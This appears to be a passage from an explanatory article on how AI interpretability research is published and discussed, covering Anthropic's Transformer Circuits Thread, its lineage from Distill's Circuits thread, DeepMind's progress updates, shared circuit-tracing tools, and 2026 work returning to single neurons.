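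Researchers who split a network's activity into features must choose in advance how many to look for, and if they choose too many, they may break real features into pieces. In one note, Trenton Bricken and colleagues suggested choosing the number that gives the most compact description. A longer list of features takes more information to store, but each example then needs fewer of them. On artificial data, where they knew the right number, that number gave the best balance of compactness and accuracy. They had not yet tried this on a real model, a test that a conference reviewer would probably have wanted to see.

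In another note, the team announced that it would focus on splitting up activity in this way, although it was not yet convinced that the resulting features were the "fundamental truth" of a model. Five months later it published a long paper that used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model. Because of the note, other researchers already knew about the plan and the team's doubts by then.

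The update also reviewed recent work by other groups at some length. It named its editors, Olah, Joshua Batson and Shan Carter.

Anthropic also used an update in September 2025 to recheck a result from one of its long papers, that a model represents a text and its translation with similar features. The similarity grew with the length of the text, which might have been an artefact of the measurement. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs and found more overlap in the last ones, which suggested that the model does build a fuller understanding as it reads.

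A month earlier, Anthropic had published a "circuit vignette" by Isaac Kauvar, which comes closest to the short article on one circuit that Distill's organisers had planned. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to act as a preschool student, it answered that it didn't know the square root of 27, though it could otherwise give the number. Kauvar traced this to features for children and for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" response. When he strengthened one of these features and asked the model its age, it answered that it was five.

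The June 2026 update has only one post, which is by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson and names Nick Turner as editor. The work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the company's researchers mentor participants. A sparse autoencoder normally lists the active features for each token (a word or part of a word), so even a short conversation can produce thousands. They instead averaged the model's activity over a whole turn of the conversation before extracting features. According to Anthropic, a language model judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

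This post summarises a full paper and links to it. Similarly, Anthropic's October 2026 update describes in three paragraphs a fellow's improvement to a tool for reading a model's intermediate concepts, and links to the full version on the forum LessWrong. Both updates repeat the lab-meeting request word for word, but it now fits less well, because the posts are closer to abstracts of finished work than to passing remarks.

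The updates have come out irregularly. The team called them monthly in 2025, but it had published only twelve in the two years to April 2025.

The site's subject has also changed with the team's priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. The team now puts more effort into work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

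### How the two threads differ

| | Distill's Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone could propose an article in the open channel | Anthropic's team and fellows, sometimes with outside co-authors |
| Who decides | Earlier authors, or an editor if they disagreed | The home page describes no procedure; team members edit the updates |
| How outsiders comment | Signed comments between articles, of which one appeared | Signed comments at the end of papers, some added long after publication |
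| How others cite the work | The whole thread or a single article | A single paper, with the site's name as the venue |

Anthropic's thread is formally less open than Distill's. Its home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions but gives outsiders no way to propose an article. In practice the difference is smaller, since only two people from outside OpenAI became authors in the Distill thread. Readers can also judge the independence of Anthropic's site more easily, because it is openly a house publication of the kind Kent Anderson described.

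A site can serve as a publication venue without a journal's formal features. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, in which researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire repeated some of Anthropic's work, cites the original paper with "Transformer Circuits Thread" where a journal's name would go.

### Comments and replications under one paper

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) ends with the site's most successful use of outside comment. The researchers trained very small networks to compress artificial data and then reconstruct it. When each feature was usually absent, the networks showed superposition, storing more features than they had dimensions and tolerating some interference between them. In the simplest example, a network fitted five features into two dimensions.

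Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" credits the Distill thread and Distill's 2019 discussion article as the inspiration for inviting comments. It now has ten comments, six of which report replications. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced several of the main plots and found that some looked quite different if the network used another activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest case exactly and found a type of solution that the authors hadn't known was possible. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced other results "with very little fuss". The researchers who replicated the work before publication wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so a bug in Anthropic's code could not have misled them.

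In one of the comments that arrived after publication, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the research company Conjecture reported that a simple sparse autoencoder could recover the known features from an artificial dataset, though their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive. When Anthropic announced similar work in its May 2023 update, it acknowledged their help.

Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, described a test that the paper's assumptions could have failed. The paper assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activity, so a simple linear probe should be able to read the feature out. Other researchers had trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and found that a more complicated probe could recover the state of the board, but a linear probe could not. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features. Nanda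 found that it recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, and a linear probe could read that easily.

This is much closer to the critical commentary Distill's organisers had wanted than anything in their own thread. But the circumstances were favourable. The authors had invited people with whom they had already discussed preliminary results, and none of the ten comments disputes the main finding. The experiments were also small enough for one person to repeat. An outsider can't repeat the experiments in a paper on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights.

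At least one person joined the group through the comments. Jermyn was an independent researcher when he wrote a comment on training networks without superposition, and by May 2023 he was signing notes in the team's updates. Anthropic also began listing recent comments on its papers in its May 2023 update, since readers were unlikely to notice those added long after publication.

### Progress updates at Google DeepMind

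In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a first progress update "inspired by the Anthropic team's excellent monthly updates". Like Anthropic, the team compared its update to a lab meeting, and it said it expected to be wrong about some of the contents. The update included replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper.

In some of the replications, DeepMind's team tested ideas from Anthropic's January and February updates that year. Sparse autoencoders often end up with "dead" features that never activate, and Anthropic had suggested adding a term in training to revive them. DeepMind's team found that this worked less well than resampling, an existing remedy. It then made the new term competitive by scaling it to the share of dead features, but kept resampling as its default. It adopted one of the suggestions listed in the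 February update. The two laboratories exchanged and corrected technical advice within about three months, which is less time than NeurIPS takes to decide on a paper.

In its second update, in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders and said it had decided to give them lower priority. The series is on LessWrong, where readers can comment below each post. The team was still adding to it in June 2026, with five posts in under a week, according to the series' collection page, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*.

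Distill's Circuits thread directly influenced Anthropic's site, and Anthropic's updates directly influenced DeepMind's. DeepMind's team did not mention Distill as a model for its updates.

### Shared tools and a joint report

Releasing software gives outsiders another way to take part. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), Anthropic announced a free library for making attribution graphs, diagrams that partly show the steps a model took towards an answer. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can make, annotate and share the graphs without running any software themselves. The tools work on models whose weights are public, which partly makes up for outsiders being unable to examine Claude.

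Anthropic also published some graphs that it had not analysed and invited people to look for circuits in them. Newcomers to Distill's channel could ask for a small project, and these graphs gave people similar projects without anyone having to assign them.

Three months later, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Decode and EleutherAI published on Neuronpedia a joint report, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025). Smaller groups of authors signed the individual sections, so readers can see who was responsible for each.

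Researchers repeated Anthropic's method on several public models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a small Google model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin", but it also used shortcuts that went straight from Dallas to Austin. The researchers openly described the method's weaknesses. Each graph it produces explains one prompt, so a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general. The method also relies on transcoders, trained components that stand in for parts of the model, and these can break up patterns that the original model represents as a whole. For example, other researchers had found evidence that models arrange numbers in a spiral, but the graphs showed only separate features for particular combinations of numbers.

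Johnny Lin, who leads Neuronpedia, wrote in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) that four teams divided up the building and testing of eleven types of transcoder, which would have been a heavy burden for one team. He was promoting his own platform, but the division of work is plausible because the types could be tested separately. Lin also pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had spent a lot of time helping other groups understand and implement the method. Researchers who hope a software release will attract collaborators should plan time for that help too.

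By August 2025 people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, but making a graph takes only a prompt, so the count is weak evidence of research. A 2026 Neuronpedia newsletter is better evidence because it lists extensions by outside groups, including a version of circuit tracing that covers attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words.

### The return to single neurons in 2026

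In 2026 several groups returned to the neuron, the unit the Distill thread had started with, and published their work in different ways. Arora and colleagues published conventionally, presenting their evidence for neurons at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference.

In October, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay, on a website built for it. In it he retracts one of the Distill thread's best-known interpretations. He and Olah had presented a car feature spread across dog neurons as an example of superposition, in which later neurons would read the car back out. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads it back out. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

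He attributes most of the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later design improvements, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activity separately, he estimated in a preliminary check of a language model that about 90% of neurons have one main function. He warns that this number depends on what counts as a single function.

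Cammarata labelled the essay informal and a working hypothesis, much as the Distill thread had labelled its articles exploratory. The essay still reached readers beyond a small circle of specialists. MIT Technology Review reported both praise and objections, which the news site Newsroom America summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gave the public an unrealistic picture, saying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

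More of the evidence came three weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion on Goodfire's site with a statement of who did what, a citation entry and a browsable atlas of neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one language model and found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised blocks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

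Within another three weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) published an outside check on LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which applied the same limit on added error to 23 public models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, which supports Goodfire's claim. But the number of neurons they needed rose, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family used about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Toy Models of Superposition* included tests of this sort below its main text, but this one appeared on a different site from the work it examined.

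On 23 November, Anthropic published its contribution on its Alignment Science Blog instead of the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

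Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Dunlap published their research as two linked posts on the same day, one on the theory and one on its uses. In the second, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
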